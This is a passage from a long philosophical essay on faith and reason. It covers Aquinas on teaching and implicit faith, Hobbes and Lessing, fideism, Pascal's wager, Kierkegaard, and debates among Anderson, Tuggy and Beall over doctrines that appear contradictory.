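In *Question Eleven* of his disputed questions on truth, Aquinas explained why authority leaves the student empty. He asks there whether one human being can teach another at all, and one objection he considers starts from the fact that teachers work with signs, mostly words. If a pupil already knows the thing a word stands for, the teacher has taught him nothing. If he doesn't, the word means nothing to him, since nobody who has never come across a stone can learn what one is from hearing "stone". Augustine had concluded from similar arguments that only God teaches, by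 enlightening the mind from within.

Aquinas answers with a comparison to medicine. A sick body can often heal itself, and a doctor helps by supplying warmth or medicine that the body uses in its recovery. A pupil's mind can likewise work things out for itself, starting from principles that everyone grasps, which Aquinas calls discovery. A teacher who has already done this reasoning puts the steps into words, and the pupil reasons through them one at a time. The pupil gains knowledge by seeing that each step follows from the one before, rather than receiving it from the words themselves. Augustine was therefore right that God gives the light by which people understand, but human teachers still help people learn.

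Suppose a teacher wants a pupil to know that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. She draws a line through the top corner parallel to the base, and points out that the two outer angles at the top equal the two angles at the base. The pupil sees that the three angles at the top make a straight line, and now he knows why the sum is 180 degrees. If she had only announced the number, or had given a proof whose starting points meant nothing to him, he would have had what Aquinas calls opinion or faith. He would still have done some reasoning. *Aquinas's Views on Teaching* points out that a student who accepts a statement on trust realises that he must reject whatever contradicts it.

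Davies also concludes from Aquinas that a teacher is teaching only while somebody is learning.

A master who lectures on mysteries such as the Trinity cannot teach as the geometry teacher does, because the articles of faith do not follow from anything the student can see for himself. He can, however, treat some articles as the root of others. *Auctoritas in the Theology of St Thomas Aquinas* (Ryan, 2007) describes this as the difference between catechesis, which tells people what Christians believe, and theology, which helps them to see why it is true. But the explanation is conditional. A student who has followed *Cur Deus Homo* knows why God became man if people owe God an infinite debt and God insists on payment, but he still holds those premises on trust. He has learned a good deal without becoming a knower in the full sense of *Question Eleven*.

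Aquinas thought students could not skip the stage of trust. He said in a sermon on the creed, which Davies quotes, that people who believed only what they knew for certain could not live in the world, since they could not even believe who their fathers were. In another sermon, he told students to listen to many teachers and to care more about whether a statement is true than about who made it. He also told them to think over what they had heard, because knowledge, like food, nourishes only those who chew it.

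### Reasons that come after belief

Pope Gregory the Great preached that there is no merit in believing what reason shows, and some theologians concluded that every argument for a doctrine makes belief in it less praiseworthy. Aquinas replied, in the question on faith (available at New Advent), that this depends on whether a man was willing to believe before he had the arguments. If he would not believe without them, or would believe only reluctantly, they reduce his merit, because he ought to believe on God's authority. But a man who is already willing to believe "loves the truth he believes", so he thinks about it and collects whatever reasons he can find, and this search is a sign of greater merit.

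Aquinas compares this with feelings that come before or after a decision. In his view, a woman who gives money to a beggar only because pity overwhelms her deserves less credit than one who decides to help because it is right and then also feels pity. He also cites the gospel story of a Samaritan woman, who for him represents human reason. Other Samaritans first came to Jesus because of what she had told them, but after hearing him, they told her that they now believed because of his words rather than hers.

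If reason proves what is believed, as he thought it proves that God exists, a believer who follows the proof sees the truth, and there is less for faith to do. But the believer loses no merit, because he is still as ready to believe without the proof. Reasons given for the mysteries themselves never amount to proof, so believers still cannot see for themselves that the doctrine is true.

The distinction makes sense as an account of loyalty. If a friend tells you she was at home on Tuesday and you believe her, later seeing a photograph that confirms it does not make you less of a friend. The distinction works less well as advice about finding out what is true. Aquinas's believer looks for reasons to support what he loves, and someone who looks only for support will usually find some. His belief never depended on those reasons, so he loses nothing if they turn out to be bad. Boso makes the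 same point when he tells Anselm that nothing could shake him. Locke would have objected that Boso's confidence in the doctrine should then be no greater after the argument than before it.

Anselm and Aquinas had a partial remedy, which was to present the other side's arguments. Boso puts the unbelievers' case with some force, and promises to press any point where Anselm seems to contradict scripture until Anselm has dealt with it. Aquinas opens nearly every article with objections to his own view, and Davies counts this among Aquinas's rules for teaching. Having to answer objections tests a writer's reasons even when the belief itself is not in question, and keeps the writer from relying on arguments that have no solid basis.

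The First Vatican Council made this kind of inquiry part of official Catholic teaching in 1870. In the fourth chapter of its constitution on faith, the council taught that reason, enlightened by faith and seeking "earnestly, piously and soberly", can by God's gift reach some understanding of the mysteries, and a very fruitful one. People can reach it by comparing a mystery with things they know naturally, and by studying how the mysteries connect with one another and with the final purpose of human life. Augustine used the first method when he compared the Trinity with a mind that knows and loves itself. *Cur Deus Homo* uses the second, linking the doctrine that God became man with the doctrines of sin and eternal happiness.

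Believers can use each method to correct the other. If a believer takes the comparison with a single mind too far, it suggests that the Father and the Son are one person. But Christians also believe that the Son became man and prayed to the Father, which makes little sense if they are one person. A believer who compares these doctrines can therefore see where the comparison with a mind fails.

The council also set two limits. People can never understand the mysteries as they understand the proper objects of reason, and the mysteries remain under a kind of veil throughout this life. And no one may abandon the sense that the church has given to a doctrine in the name of a deeper understanding. An inquirer may therefore learn a good deal about what a doctrine means, but may not conclude that it is false. To an outsider, the conclusion of such an inquiry seems fixed in advance. A Catholic would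 reply that the same is true when a pupil looks up the answer to a sum and then works on it.

### Pills and sums

Thomas Hobbes thought that people should accept religious mysteries without trying to analyse them. In *Leviathan* (1651) he compared mysteries to wholesome pills, which cure the sick if swallowed whole, but which most people bring up again without effect if they chew them. He did not think people could change their opinions at will, so he argued that when Christians speak of making the understanding captive, they should mean only that a person refrains from contradicting, speaks as lawful authority commands, and lives accordingly. A person can do all of this even if he can form no idea from the words. Hobbes had political reasons for preferring quiet acceptance to curiosity, since he blamed the English civil war partly on quarrelsome preachers.

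Hobbes and Aquinas both compare teaching to medicine, but they draw opposite lessons because they expect different benefits from teaching. A pill works whether or not the patient knows what is in it. If a mystery does people good only by making them obedient or hopeful, then Hobbes is right that they need not understand it, and he may be right that study will only upset them. But if people are meant to see God in the end, as Aquinas held, a person who has no interest in understanding is not preparing for that, however well she behaves. Even in practical matters, someone who accepts a doctrine without understanding it will not know what to do in a case her teacher never mentioned.

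Unlike Aquinas, the German dramatist and critic Gotthold Ephraim Lessing thought God revealed truths so that they would become truths of reason. In *The Education of the Human Race* (1780), he argued that God educates humanity through revelation as a teacher educates a child. He saw the Old Testament as a first textbook, suited to its pupils' age, and thought pupils should not stay with a textbook longer than they need it. He compared revealed truths to the total that an arithmetic master tells his pupils in advance to guide their working. Pupils who were satisfied with the total would never learn to calculate. Four years later, Kant similarly described enlightenment as people growing out of an immaturity for which they are themselves to blame.

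A geometry example shows what an answer given in advance can do. Pupils mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, with no three lines crossing at the same place inside it. Then they count the regions. One point leaves 1 region, two points make 2, three make 4, four make 8 and five make 16. Nearly everyone expects six points to make 32. The teacher tells them the answer is 31.

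A pupil who writes down 31 and goes home is in the position of Aquinas's empty student. One who keeps working now knows that doubling is the wrong rule, and may look again at the drawing. The circle starts as one region. Each new line adds one, and so does each place where two lines cross. Six points form 15 pairs, which gives 15 lines. Every crossing belongs to a set of four points, and there are 15 such sets. The total is

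1 + 15 + 15 = 31.

He might never have looked for this rule if the teacher had not told him the answer, but he no longer needs to take her word for it.

Another pupil notices that 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 is also 31, and decides that each new number is the sum of the five before it. His rule fits the teacher's answer equally well, and he may be just as pleased with it. The two rules first disagree at seven points, where the rule about lines and crossings gives 1 + 21 + 35 = 57 and the rule about sums gives 61. The pupils can check by drawing the seventh point and counting the regions, and they will find 57. A believer who has found a satisfying explanation of a mystery has no such check, so she cannot be sure that her explanation isn't wrong, as the second pupil's was.

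Lessing tried his method even on the Trinity. He suggested, only as a possibility, that God must have a complete idea of himself, that a complete idea would have to include his necessary existence, and that the idea would then be as real as God is. This is close to the argument from the mind's inner word that Aquinas had already rejected as a proof, and it also has the problem that an idea of existing is not the same as existing.

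Two of Lessing's claims are hard to reconcile. Early in the essay he says that revelation gives people nothing reason would not have reached by itself, only sooner. Later he asks why religion should not lead people to ideas about God that reason would never have reached alone. The circle suggests a way to hold both claims, at least roughly, since reason may be able to confirm a truth that nobody would have thought to look for without a hint. But Lessing still disagrees with the council, because he expected people to finish working out the revealed truths and no longer need revelation, whereas the council taught that nobody finishes this work in this life.

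### Do people want an explanation?

Psychologists have asked whether ordinary people are more like Boso or more like Hobbes's patient. In *Science Demands Explanation, Religion Tolerates Mystery* (2020), Emily Liquin, Emlen Metz and Tania Lombrozo asked participants about "why" questions in science and religion, such as why the Earth goes around the Sun and why there is a God. Participants judged how much each question needed an explanation and how acceptable it was to answer that it is a mystery. Both religious believers and non-believers thought the scientific questions needed explaining more, and both were readier to accept a mystery in religion.

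The difference seems to come from what people expect of each subject, and not only from their being surer about the Earth than about God. Doubt could have explained it, since there is not much point in explaining something that may not be so. The researchers tested this in two further studies, one adjusting statistically for how confident people were in each statement, and the other comparing scientific and religious statements in which the same person was equally confident. The difference remained both times.

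*Varieties of Ignorance* (Telli Davoodi and Lombrozo, 2022) reports three experiments on how people describe their own ignorance, with 2,524 participants in the United States, most of them Christian. When participants could not answer a scientific question, they tended to say that the answer was unknown to them, whereas they tended to call an unanswered religious question a mystery, meaning that nobody knows. They also thought the scientific questions were more worth investigating and more likely to be answered by investigation. In the later experiments, participants took "unknown" as a stronger sign than "mystery" that a speaker cares about knowledge, and they thought that ignorance threatens science more than it threatens religion.

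Some of this would have disappointed Augustine and Anselm, because they treated a mystery as something to think about, and many of these participants seem to have treated the word as a reason to stop. But part of the pattern agrees with theology. Aquinas also thought that nobody can explain why there is a God, and a Christian who says that nobody knows how three Persons are one God is repeating orthodox doctrine. Someone may accept "it is a mystery" there and still want to know why God became man. The experiments measured how people judge questions and answers, so they do not show how many believers would go on to read Anselm's answer in *Cur Deus Homo*.

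## May faith hold a truth against reason?

Anselm and Aquinas could look for reasons calmly because they were sure that good reasoning would never conflict with the faith. Other Christians thought believers should not wait for rational support, and a few seemed to welcome a conflict between faith and reason. Fideism, from the Latin word for faith, is the view that faith does not depend on reason, or may oppose it.

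The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fideism* starts from a definition that Alvin Plantinga reports, a reliance on faith alone that leads a person to disparage reason. It points out that a fideist in this sense still wants the truth, while a sceptic doubts that anyone can find it. The definition covers both the claim that faith may go beyond the evidence and the claim that it may go against it, and the two need different defences. Most of the well-known fideists defend only the first, milder claim.

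### A name that few people accept

Carroll (2008), in *The traditions of fideism*, found two separate origins for the word, both in nineteenth-century France. In 1854 a Catholic priest, the Abbé Robitaille, applied it to Félicité de Lamennais, who had argued that human reason alone could not reach real knowledge of God. Lamennais thought that faith in reason had helped cause the French Revolution and its horrors. In 1879 the Lutheran theologian Eugène Ménégoz used the same word for his own view, apparently thinking he had coined it. He learned of the Catholic use only in 1907, when the word appeared in a papal encyclical.

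Ménégoz and his colleague Auguste Sabatier taught that faith itself saves people, whatever doctrines they accept. They thought that believers in every age express their faith in the language of their time, and can give up old wording when science or history discredits it. Such faith has no fixed statements to hold against reason. But Catholic theologians used "fideism" as a reproach, and their use prevailed. Writers now apply the term to anyone they think relies too much on faith, and those people usually reject the label. They say they object to a narrow account of reason, such as the rule that every belief needs evidence, and not to reasoning itself.

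Two recent philosophers, C. Stephen Evans and John Bishop, accept the name "fideist". Evans argues that pride and self-centredness damage human reason, and that faith conflicts only with this damaged reason. This is a risky defence, because anyone who loses an argument can say the winner's reason is damaged. Bishop is more cautious. He thinks the evidence about God is ambiguous, and that under certain moral conditions a person may act on the assumption that God exists while admitting the evidence does not establish it.

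Tertullian, a North African theologian who died around 230, wrote *credibile est, quia ineptum est*, roughly "it is credible because it is unfitting". He often appears as the first fideist because of a misquotation of this line, *credo quia absurdum*, "I believe because it is absurd". He was arguing against Marcion, who denied that God had really become a man. Carroll reports the historian Eric Osborn's explanation that God and a mortal man are so different that any real union of them must look unfitting. If the union looked natural, either the God would not really be God or the man would not really be a man. On Osborn's reading, Tertullian was making a point about one doctrine and thought that most unfitting claims are false.

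Some of the difficulty remains even after the quotation is corrected, because Tertullian added that the resurrection "is certain, because it is impossible". Osborn thinks Tertullian used paradox on purpose, imitating St Paul, to make his argument more striking. That is plausible, but it is understandable that some readers thought he was praising absurdity.

### Two ways of giving up on proof

In 1562 a Latin translation of Sextus Empiricus gave European readers the arguments of the Pyrrhonists, ancient sceptics who suspended judgement on disputed questions and lived by appearances and custom. Catholics and Protestants were then arguing about how to settle religious questions. Catholics relied on their church's teaching authority, and Protestants on what each believer found in scripture with the guidance of the Holy Spirit. Some Catholics used the sceptics' arguments against Protestantism.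 If reason cannot settle anything, they said, nobody has a good reason to become a Protestant, so a Catholic should remain one on faith alone. But the same argument gives a Lutheran an equally good reason to remain a Lutheran.

The philosopher Terence Penelhum divides the fideists who used sceptical arguments into two kinds. Conformist fideists, among whom he counts Michel de Montaigne and Pierre Bayle, follow the religion they inherited much as sceptics follow custom, without claiming to have shown that it is true. Evangelical fideists, such as Blaise Pascal and Søren Kierkegaard, think that the sceptic and the believer are opposites, but that the sceptics unintentionally helped Christianity by showing that reason cannot supply grounds for the commitment that faith requires.

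Conformism was attractive during the wars of religion because it let people live peacefully with their neighbours, but it gave them no reason to think their neighbours' creed was true. The same rule would have made Montaigne a Muslim if he had been born in Constantinople. Bayle does not fit the conformist label very well, since someone who accepts doctrines to which reason has unanswerable objections is doing much more than following custom.

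An evangelical fideist must instead explain how anyone can sensibly make a complete commitment without grounds for it. Pascal thought self-interest could justify the first step.

### Pascal's wager

Pascal (1623–1662), a French mathematician, had a mystical experience in 1654 and spent much of his remaining life on a defence of Christianity. He did not try to prove it. Christians themselves call their faith foolishness, he wrote, so they would break their word if they proved it, and philosophical arguments could at most reach the "god of the philosophers". In his *Pensées* he says that on God's existence "Reason can determine nothing". He adds that nobody can stay neutral, because a person who does not choose to believe has in effect chosen not to. He therefore compares what people stand to gain and lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the possible outcomes:

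| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Believe | Infinite gain | No loss or a finite loss, or a finite gain |
| Disbelieve | Infinite loss | Finite gain |

Decision theorists compare such options by their expected value, which they find by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose that God exists with probability *p*, that believers then receive a reward *R*, and that living as a believer has a cost *c* whether or not God exists. If disbelief counts as zero, the expected value of believing is

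*pR* − *c*.

If *R* is infinite, then *pR* is infinite for any probability above zero, and no finite loss can outweigh it. So even a person who thinks there is one chance in a billion that God exists should still believe. The infinite loss in the table strengthens the case further.

The argument works only if the reward is infinite. If *R* is 1,000,000 and *p* is 0.001, then *pR* is only 1,000. If believing means giving up 2,000, its expected value is −1,000, so the person does better not to believe. Believing would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 0.002.

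Pascal's wager gives people a motive to believe but no evidence. Pascal would have agreed, because he thought there was no evidence on either side. He knew that people cannot simply decide to believe, so he advised them to behave like believers, going to Mass and taking holy water, until belief followed. Many critics find this manipulative. The American philosopher William James wrote that if he were God he would probably enjoy denying such believers their reward. In Pascal's defence, he offered the wager only as a first step towards real faith.

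The many-gods objection is more serious. Pascal's table includes only one God, but other gods might exist and reward other people. Suppose that one religion has a probability of 0.1 and another a probability of 0.0001, and that each promises infinite happiness to its own followers alone. Both have an infinite expected value, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the first, although it is a thousand times more probable. Disbelief also has an infinite expected value if there is any chance that God rewards honest doubters with infinite happiness. So does tossing a coin and becoming a believer only if it lands heads, because half of infinity is still infinite.

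Jeff Jordan replies that the wager need not favour one religion over another to show that atheism and agnosticism are irrational. But it shows this only if people without religious belief have no chance of the reward. Pascal could hardly be sure of that, since he described God as "infinitely incomprehensible".

Joshua Golding changes the question to whether people should live a religious life. For this, they need only think that God's existence is possible and that such a life gives them a slightly better chance of a good relationship with God. He also gives that relationship a finite value, so that probabilities matter again. If the relationship is worth 1,000,000, the first religion in the example has an expected value of 100,000 and the second only 100.

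But if the value is finite, ordinary goods might outweigh it, as the cost of 2,000 did earlier. Golding answers that a good relationship with God is better in kind, and that no quantity of other goods could equal it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that expected value needs a single scale, which a difference in kind seems to rule out. Golding could instead rank lives by their chance of achieving the relationship and use other goods only to break ties. But then even a tiny difference in that chance would outweigh everything else in a person's life, and the problem with infinity would return.

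An infinite reward also makes the wager easy to abuse. Suppose a stranger promises a woman endless happiness if she gives him her house. By Pascal's arithmetic, this is a better offer than any honest buyer could make, as long as she thinks there is some chance he is telling the truth. Pascal could say that Christianity is much more credible than the stranger, but a higher probability makes no difference in his calculation.

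James himself defended a more limited permission to believe. The English philosopher W. K. Clifford had written that it is always wrong to believe anything "upon insufficient evidence". James replied that avoiding mistakes and finding the truth are separate aims, and that a person who always waits for evidence will miss some truths. For example, someone who won't be friendly until he has proof that other people like him may never get that proof. James thought people may believe without sufficient evidence when the evidence cannot settle an important question, they cannot avoid choosing, and both answers seem possible to them. He claimed only that belief is then no less rational than doubt, and he did not allow anyone to believe what the evidence has refuted. The comparison with friendship is imperfect because trust may make other people friendlier but cannot make God exist.

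### Kierkegaard on proof

The Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard (1813–1855) thought that proof would destroy faith. He published much of his work under the names of invented authors, so scholars disagree about how much of it he believed himself. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Scholars and scientists only ever approximate the truth, and later research may overturn their results.
2. Faith is a complete and passionate commitment.
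3. A belief that rests on research can be no firmer than the latest results.
4. Such a belief is therefore not faith.

A philosophical proof would be no better. People could accept its conclusion "indifferently", as they accept a theorem, and he thought that nothing they could believe in so coolly would be God. He thought faith needs uncertainty, and described the believer as someone out on 70,000 fathoms of water who still has faith.

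Kierkegaard seems right that faith cannot wait for evidence, but he has not shown that evidence would destroy it. Trust in a marriage works similarly. A man who hires a detective to follow his wife, and decides each month from the report whether to stay with her, may know more about her than most husbands know about their wives. But he does not trust her, because his commitment depends on the next report. A woman who has been married for thirty years also has a great deal of evidence about her husband, and it does not stop her from trusting him. Even proof would leave something to decide, since the New Testament letter of James describes devils who believe that there is one God and tremble. Aquinas also thought that proof replaces belief on the point it proves, but he did not think this left the believer worse off.

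The philosopher J. L. Mackie accused Kierkegaard of recommending "intellectual Russian roulette", because a person who commits to a faith without evidence might end up believing anything. Kierkegaard's defenders reply that Christianity looks absurd only to people outside the faith, including some of the fictional authors under whose names he wrote. On their reading, he was telling people who already have faith not to be embarrassed that they cannot derive it from premises everyone accepts. This may reassure a Christian, but it does not help the person Mackie was worried about, who is still choosing between religions.

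Whether Kierkegaard was a fideist depends on which part of the definition one uses. He thought that faith needs no support from reason. He even described it as "believing against the understanding", but he added that nobody can believe nonsense this way, because a believer's understanding lets her recognise it as nonsense, which prevents her from believing it. For him, a believer uses her understanding to find its limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that faith, for Kierkegaard, is incomprehensible without being irrational. If so, he was not a fideist in the stronger sense. But his position requires people to tell the incomprehensible from nonsense, which is difficult when a doctrine looks like a contradiction.

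### The Catholic answer

The Catholic Church has repeatedly rejected fideism. The First Vatican Council agreed with Aquinas that truth cannot contradict truth, and taught that the same God gives people both faith and reason, though it did not use the word "fideism". Pope John Paul II repeated this teaching in his encyclical *Fides et Ratio* (1998). In section 55 he warned of a resurgence of fideism, which he said fails to recognise that rational knowledge and philosophy matter for understanding the faith and for "the very possibility of belief in God".

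Carroll observes that the pope put several views under this heading. One was "biblicism", which treats the reading of scripture as the only test of truth. Another was disdain for the classical philosophy from which the church took many of its doctrinal terms. The pope's objection to this disdain is fair, because a theologian who knows no Greek philosophy will struggle to say what "consubstantial" means.

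The Protestant theologian Karl Barth held almost the opposite view. He thought that a Christian who argues for God's existence from neutral premises only pretends to share the unbeliever's starting point, and offers God support that God does not need. But a Christian is not pretending if she says openly that she already believes and gives an argument that other people can check.

The Catholic position is riskier for the believer than fideism is. If truth cannot contradict truth, a sound argument against a doctrine would show either that the doctrine is false or that the church has misunderstood it. A Catholic may be confident that no such argument exists, but she still has to answer the arguments people bring. A fideist who refuses to listen cannot be argued out of his belief, but the follower of a rival religion can refuse in the same way, and then neither can show the other where he is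 wrong.

Duncan Pritchard, who calls his view "quasi-fideism", replies that everyone is in this position to some extent. He follows Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that people can doubt and check some things only because they leave others undoubted, as a door turns only because its hinges stay in place. Pritchard thinks a believer's basic religious commitments may be hinges of this kind. But nearly everyone shares commitments like the one that the world existed yesterday, and could hardly function without them, while many people live without any religious commitment.

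### When a doctrine keeps looking contradictory

Catholics and Kierkegaard agree that nobody should believe nonsense, but they do not say what to do when a doctrine still looks contradictory after years of thought. Tuggy (2009), in *Anderson, PARADOX IN CHRISTIAN THEOLOGY*, a review of James Anderson's 2007 book, puts the problem as three claims that cannot all be true. Applied to the Trinity, they are:

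1. If a claim still seems contradictory after careful thought, I should not believe it.
2. The orthodox doctrine of the Trinity still seems contradictory after careful thought.
3. I should believe the orthodox doctrine of the Trinity.

Most philosophers who defend the doctrine deny the second claim and offer an interpretation that looks consistent. Others deny the third and give up the orthodox doctrine. Anderson denies the first. He examined the leading modern interpretations of the Trinity and of the Incarnation, the doctrine that Christ is both God and man, and concluded that each is either paradoxical or unorthodox. He argues that believers may still rationally accept these doctrines, because the contradiction is only apparent and comes from an ambiguity that nobody has identified.

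Ordinary speech contains similar ambiguities. A man might say that he is concerned about his wife's operation and also that he is not. He cares what happens to her but isn't worried, because he knows the surgeon is very good. The man can explain the two meanings, but nobody can do this for the Trinity. Anderson therefore uses another example, which Scacewater (2016) recounts in *PARADOX IN CHRISTIAN THEOLOGY*. Three-dimensional people tell an inhabitant of a two-dimensional world that an object is both triangular and circular. He cannot see how this could be so, but it is true, because the object is a cone.

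The Flatlander can reasonably believe what they tell him only if he already has good reason to trust them. Anderson holds that if Christianity is true, believers can be justified in taking the Bible as a reliable message from God. An apparent contradiction is normally a reason to give up a belief, but he thinks it isn't one here, because believers also know that God is incomprehensible and should expect statements about him to look contradictory.

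*In defence of mystery* (Anderson, 2005) replied to an article in which Tuggy called it unacceptable to appeal to mystery when faced with an apparent contradiction. Tuggy's main objection to Anderson's later book is that its doctrine of incomprehensibility is too weak for Anderson's purpose, because it amounts to saying that people know God only in part. A child does not understand the sexual side of her parents' marriage, but that does not mean she will run into contradictions when she thinks about her parents.

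A calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a believer is 90% sure that a doctrine comes from God and not from human error, so that the odds are nine to one. Suppose also that half of all doctrines that come from human error look contradictory after long study. If half of the doctrines that come from God look that way too, the appearance of contradiction is no evidence either way, and she should remain 90% sure. If only one in twenty of them does, the odds fall to

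9 × 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9

to one, and she should be only about 47% sure. Anderson needs a figure close to the first. Tuggy argues that nobody knows what the figure is, so believers cannot rule out that they made the paradox themselves by misreading the Bible or by bad reasoning.

Tuggy concluded in *On positive mysterianism* (2011) that Anderson's position is "at best a temporarily reasonable" one. He conceded on his blog, trinities, that it can in principle be reasonable to believe an apparent contradiction. He added that he and Anderson disagree mostly about whether to read the Bible in a way that produces one.

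Such a belief might be reasonable only for a time. If a timetable that is usually right lists the 9.15 both as stopping at Reading and as not stopping there, a traveller may assume that a footnote explains the difference. If she has read all the footnotes and asked at the station without finding an explanation, she should suspect a misprint. Anderson could answer that the traveller knows where to look, whereas the explanation of the Trinity may be beyond human minds as they are now. But in that case no failed search, however long, would count against the doctrine.

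### Accepting the contradiction

In *Christ*, the philosopher Jc Beall (2019) proposes that Christ seems contradictory because he is contradictory, so theologians may not need to explain the contradiction away. On this view, Christ cannot change as God but can change as a man, so "Christ can change" is both true and false. Beall does not claim to have proved this, only that theologians should take it seriously.

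Most logicians would object that a contradiction implies everything. On the standard account of logic, anyone who accepts one can argue like this:

1. Christ can change, and it is false that Christ can change.
2. Therefore, Christ can change.
3. Therefore, either Christ can change or the moon is cheese.
4. But it is false that Christ can change.
5. Therefore, the moon is cheese.

Beall uses a different logic, in which a sentence can be true, false, both or neither. If "Christ can change" is both true and false, then the third line is true because its first half is true, and the fourth is also true. The fifth can still be false and not also true, so the last step is invalid. A theologian who uses this logic can accept the contradiction about Christ without accepting anything about the moon.

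Another objection is that people who accept one contradiction have no grounds for rejecting any other. Beall replies that the strangeness of quantum physics is no reason to think that everything is strange. On his view, true contradictions are rare, and each needs its own reason for being accepted. One candidate is "This sentence is false", which is true if it is false and false if it is true. In Christ's case, the reason is his role, because Christians need him to be perfect enough to worship and limited enough to suffer as they do. In 2019 Beall applied the idea only to Christ and preferred a different solution for the Trinity, but his later book, *Divine Contradiction*, extends it to the Trinity.

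Anderson, in *On the virtues of neutrality*, accepts that contradictory theology is a live option but thinks Beall has put off the hardest questions. Christians would need good grounds for accepting the creeds, for reading them as contradictory, and for thinking that a contradiction can be true. They would also need to explain why the strong impression that contradictions are impossible does not undermine these beliefs. Beall answers that people are justified in believing something until they have a good reason to reject it, but for most people, discovering that a belief contradicts itself is a very good reason to reject it.

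### What a bad source could get away with

On the blog trinities, Tuggy imagines a guru named Opi who teaches that he is eternally the smartest teacher of all, and that there is eternally a smarter one. His disciples ask which word he is using in two senses, since that could remove the contradiction, but he refuses to tell them. Tuggy thinks they should conclude that the teaching is false, because they are surer that its two halves conflict than that each half is true.

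Anderson could agree about Opi, since a guru's intelligence is not a divine mystery. But if Opi claimed to be passing on the words of an incomprehensible god, disciples who already believed that claim could dismiss the contradiction just as Anderson's believers do. According to Scacewater, Anderson accepts that his model could justify doctrines in other religions with a personal god who gives specific revelations. Beall would want a motive for the contradiction, but Opi could invent one, for example by teaching that only someone who is both the highest and not the highest can lead others to enlightenment.

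| Position | What people who hold it must give up | What a bad source could get away with |
|---|---|---|
| The contradiction is only apparent, and believers may live with it. | The right to reject a doctrine about God because it keeps looking contradictory | Any contradiction on a subject that its followers already think is beyond them |
| Believers may live with an apparent contradiction only for a time. | Any doctrine that nobody can make consistent, even if it is true | Falsehoods that are consistent, and contradictions for as long as followers expect an explanation |
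| The contradiction is true. | The rule that no contradiction is true, and the usual way of refuting a doctrine | A contradiction that it has made essential to its central story |

Tuggy's position, in the second row, gives a bad source the least opportunity to mislead people. It keeps Dharmakirti's check for contradictions, but people who follow it might reject something true, as the Flatlander would if he stopped believing in the cone.

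None of the three positions protects against a source too vague to contradict itself. Tuggy, in another post on trinities, distinguishes mysteries that seem to have too much content, because they imply both a statement and its denial, from mysteries with so little content that people barely grasp them. The English bishop Edward Stillingfleet relied on obscurity in a 1691 sermon, calling it "strange Boldness" to talk of contradictions in things above people's reach. Tuggy thinks this defence is dangerous because the speaker admits that he largely does not know what he is talking about. The defence also leaves unanswered Guillon's question about what the doctrine means.

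The Flatlander has an advantage over believers and Opi's disciples because he can ask the three-dimensional people what he will see if they push the object through his world. They can predict a dot that grows into a circle if it enters point first, and a triangle when it is halfway through if it enters on its side. If both predictions come true, he has good evidence that the contradiction is only apparent, even though he still cannot picture a cone. Opi's disciples could demand a similar test from him, and should be suspicious if he refused, but nobody has yet thought of one for the Trinity.

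## Who may interpret a revelation, and what do others owe the interpreters?

The Flatlander can directly question the people who told him about the cone, but most believers have to ask other human beings, such as priests, rabbis and jurists, what a revelation says and what follows from it. These interpreters have usually studied far more than the people who consult them, but they make mistakes and sometimes contradict one another.

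### The learned and the simple

Aquinas thought that ordinary Christians could leave many details of their religion to people who had studied it. In the question on faith at New Advent, he says that faith is directly about whatever brings people to eternal happiness, which the articles of faith set out, and only secondarily about everything else in scripture, such as Abraham having two sons or Jesse being David's father. He compares this with courage, which is directly about facing death for the common good and only secondarily about carrying a sword.

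Everyone must believe the articles explicitly, which means having each statement in mind and accepting it. For the rest, implicit faith is enough, which means being ready to believe whatever a trusted source teaches without knowing each teaching. A ploughman who has never heard of Jesse believes implicitly that Jesse was David's father, because he is ready to believe whatever scripture contains. If he learns that this is in scripture, he must believe it explicitly.

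Aquinas held that ordinary believers can't leave the hardest doctrines to experts. Since the coming of Christ, he argued, learned and simple people alike must believe explicitly in the mysteries of Christ that the church proclaims in public, chiefly the Incarnation. They must also believe explicitly in the Trinity, because the story of Christ includes the Son who became man and the Holy Spirit by whom Mary conceived him. Aquinas required less of people who lived before Christ. He thought that learned Jews had known what their sacrifices foreshadowed, while simple people had known it only "under a veil". Pagans who never received a revelation could have had implicit faith in Christ by trusting God to save people in whatever way he pleased.

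Explicit belief in this sense requires little understanding. Sperber's pupil Bob has it because he has his teacher's sentence in mind and accepts it. Aquinas seems to have expected many believers to be like Bob. He said that nobody should examine simple people on subtle points without suspecting that heretics have misled them. He also said that simple people who turn out to be wrong are not at fault if they aren't stubborn about it. By this standard, many of the evangelicals who told Lifeway's researchers that the Holy Spirit is a force need only a correction.

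Aquinas justifies dividing the work in this way by how he believed revelation comes down through ranks, from higher angels to lower ones, from angels to human beings, and from learned people to everyone else. Those who teach must therefore know more and believe more of it explicitly. He cites Pope Gregory's reading of a line in the book of Job, in which oxen are ploughing and asses are feeding beside them. Gregory took the oxen to stand for the learned and the asses for simple believers, who ought to stay close to the learned.

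An objector says this seems unsafe because the learned can be wrong. Aquinas replies that simple people rest their faith on God's teaching, and on the learned only so far as the learned keep to it. A teacher's error does not harm the faith of pupils who think he believes correctly.

Suppose a priest misremembers the text and tells the ploughman that David's father was Saul. The ploughman now has a false belief, but he is still ready to believe whatever scripture teaches, and he will drop the mistake when someone shows him the passage. Likewise, a patient whose pharmacist misreads a prescription keeps her trust in her doctor, but she has still taken the wrong tablets. On Aquinas's reply, the ploughman remains loyal to God but may still believe something false, which matters if the priest's mistake concerns how the ploughman should live.

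As an exception, Aquinas held that simple people do go wrong if they hold obstinately to an error against the faith of the universal church, which he thought could not err. But a ploughman whose priest contradicts the church has to learn this from someone, and he would normally ask the priest. Newman argued in 1859 that ordinary believers in the fourth century had kept the orthodox faith better than their bishops, many of whom gave way to the followers of Arius, who denied that the Son is fully God. These believers could do so only because they had explicit beliefs of their own to compare with what the bishops told them.

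### Calvin's attack

John Calvin thought implicit faith was ignorance under a more respectable name. In *Of Faith*, a chapter of his *Institutes* available online at CCEL, he asks whether it is faith "to understand nothing" and merely submit to the church. For him faith is knowledge, and a believer must know that God has become a kind father to her through Christ. She is not saved by being ready to accept whatever the church decides, or by leaving the inquiry to the church.

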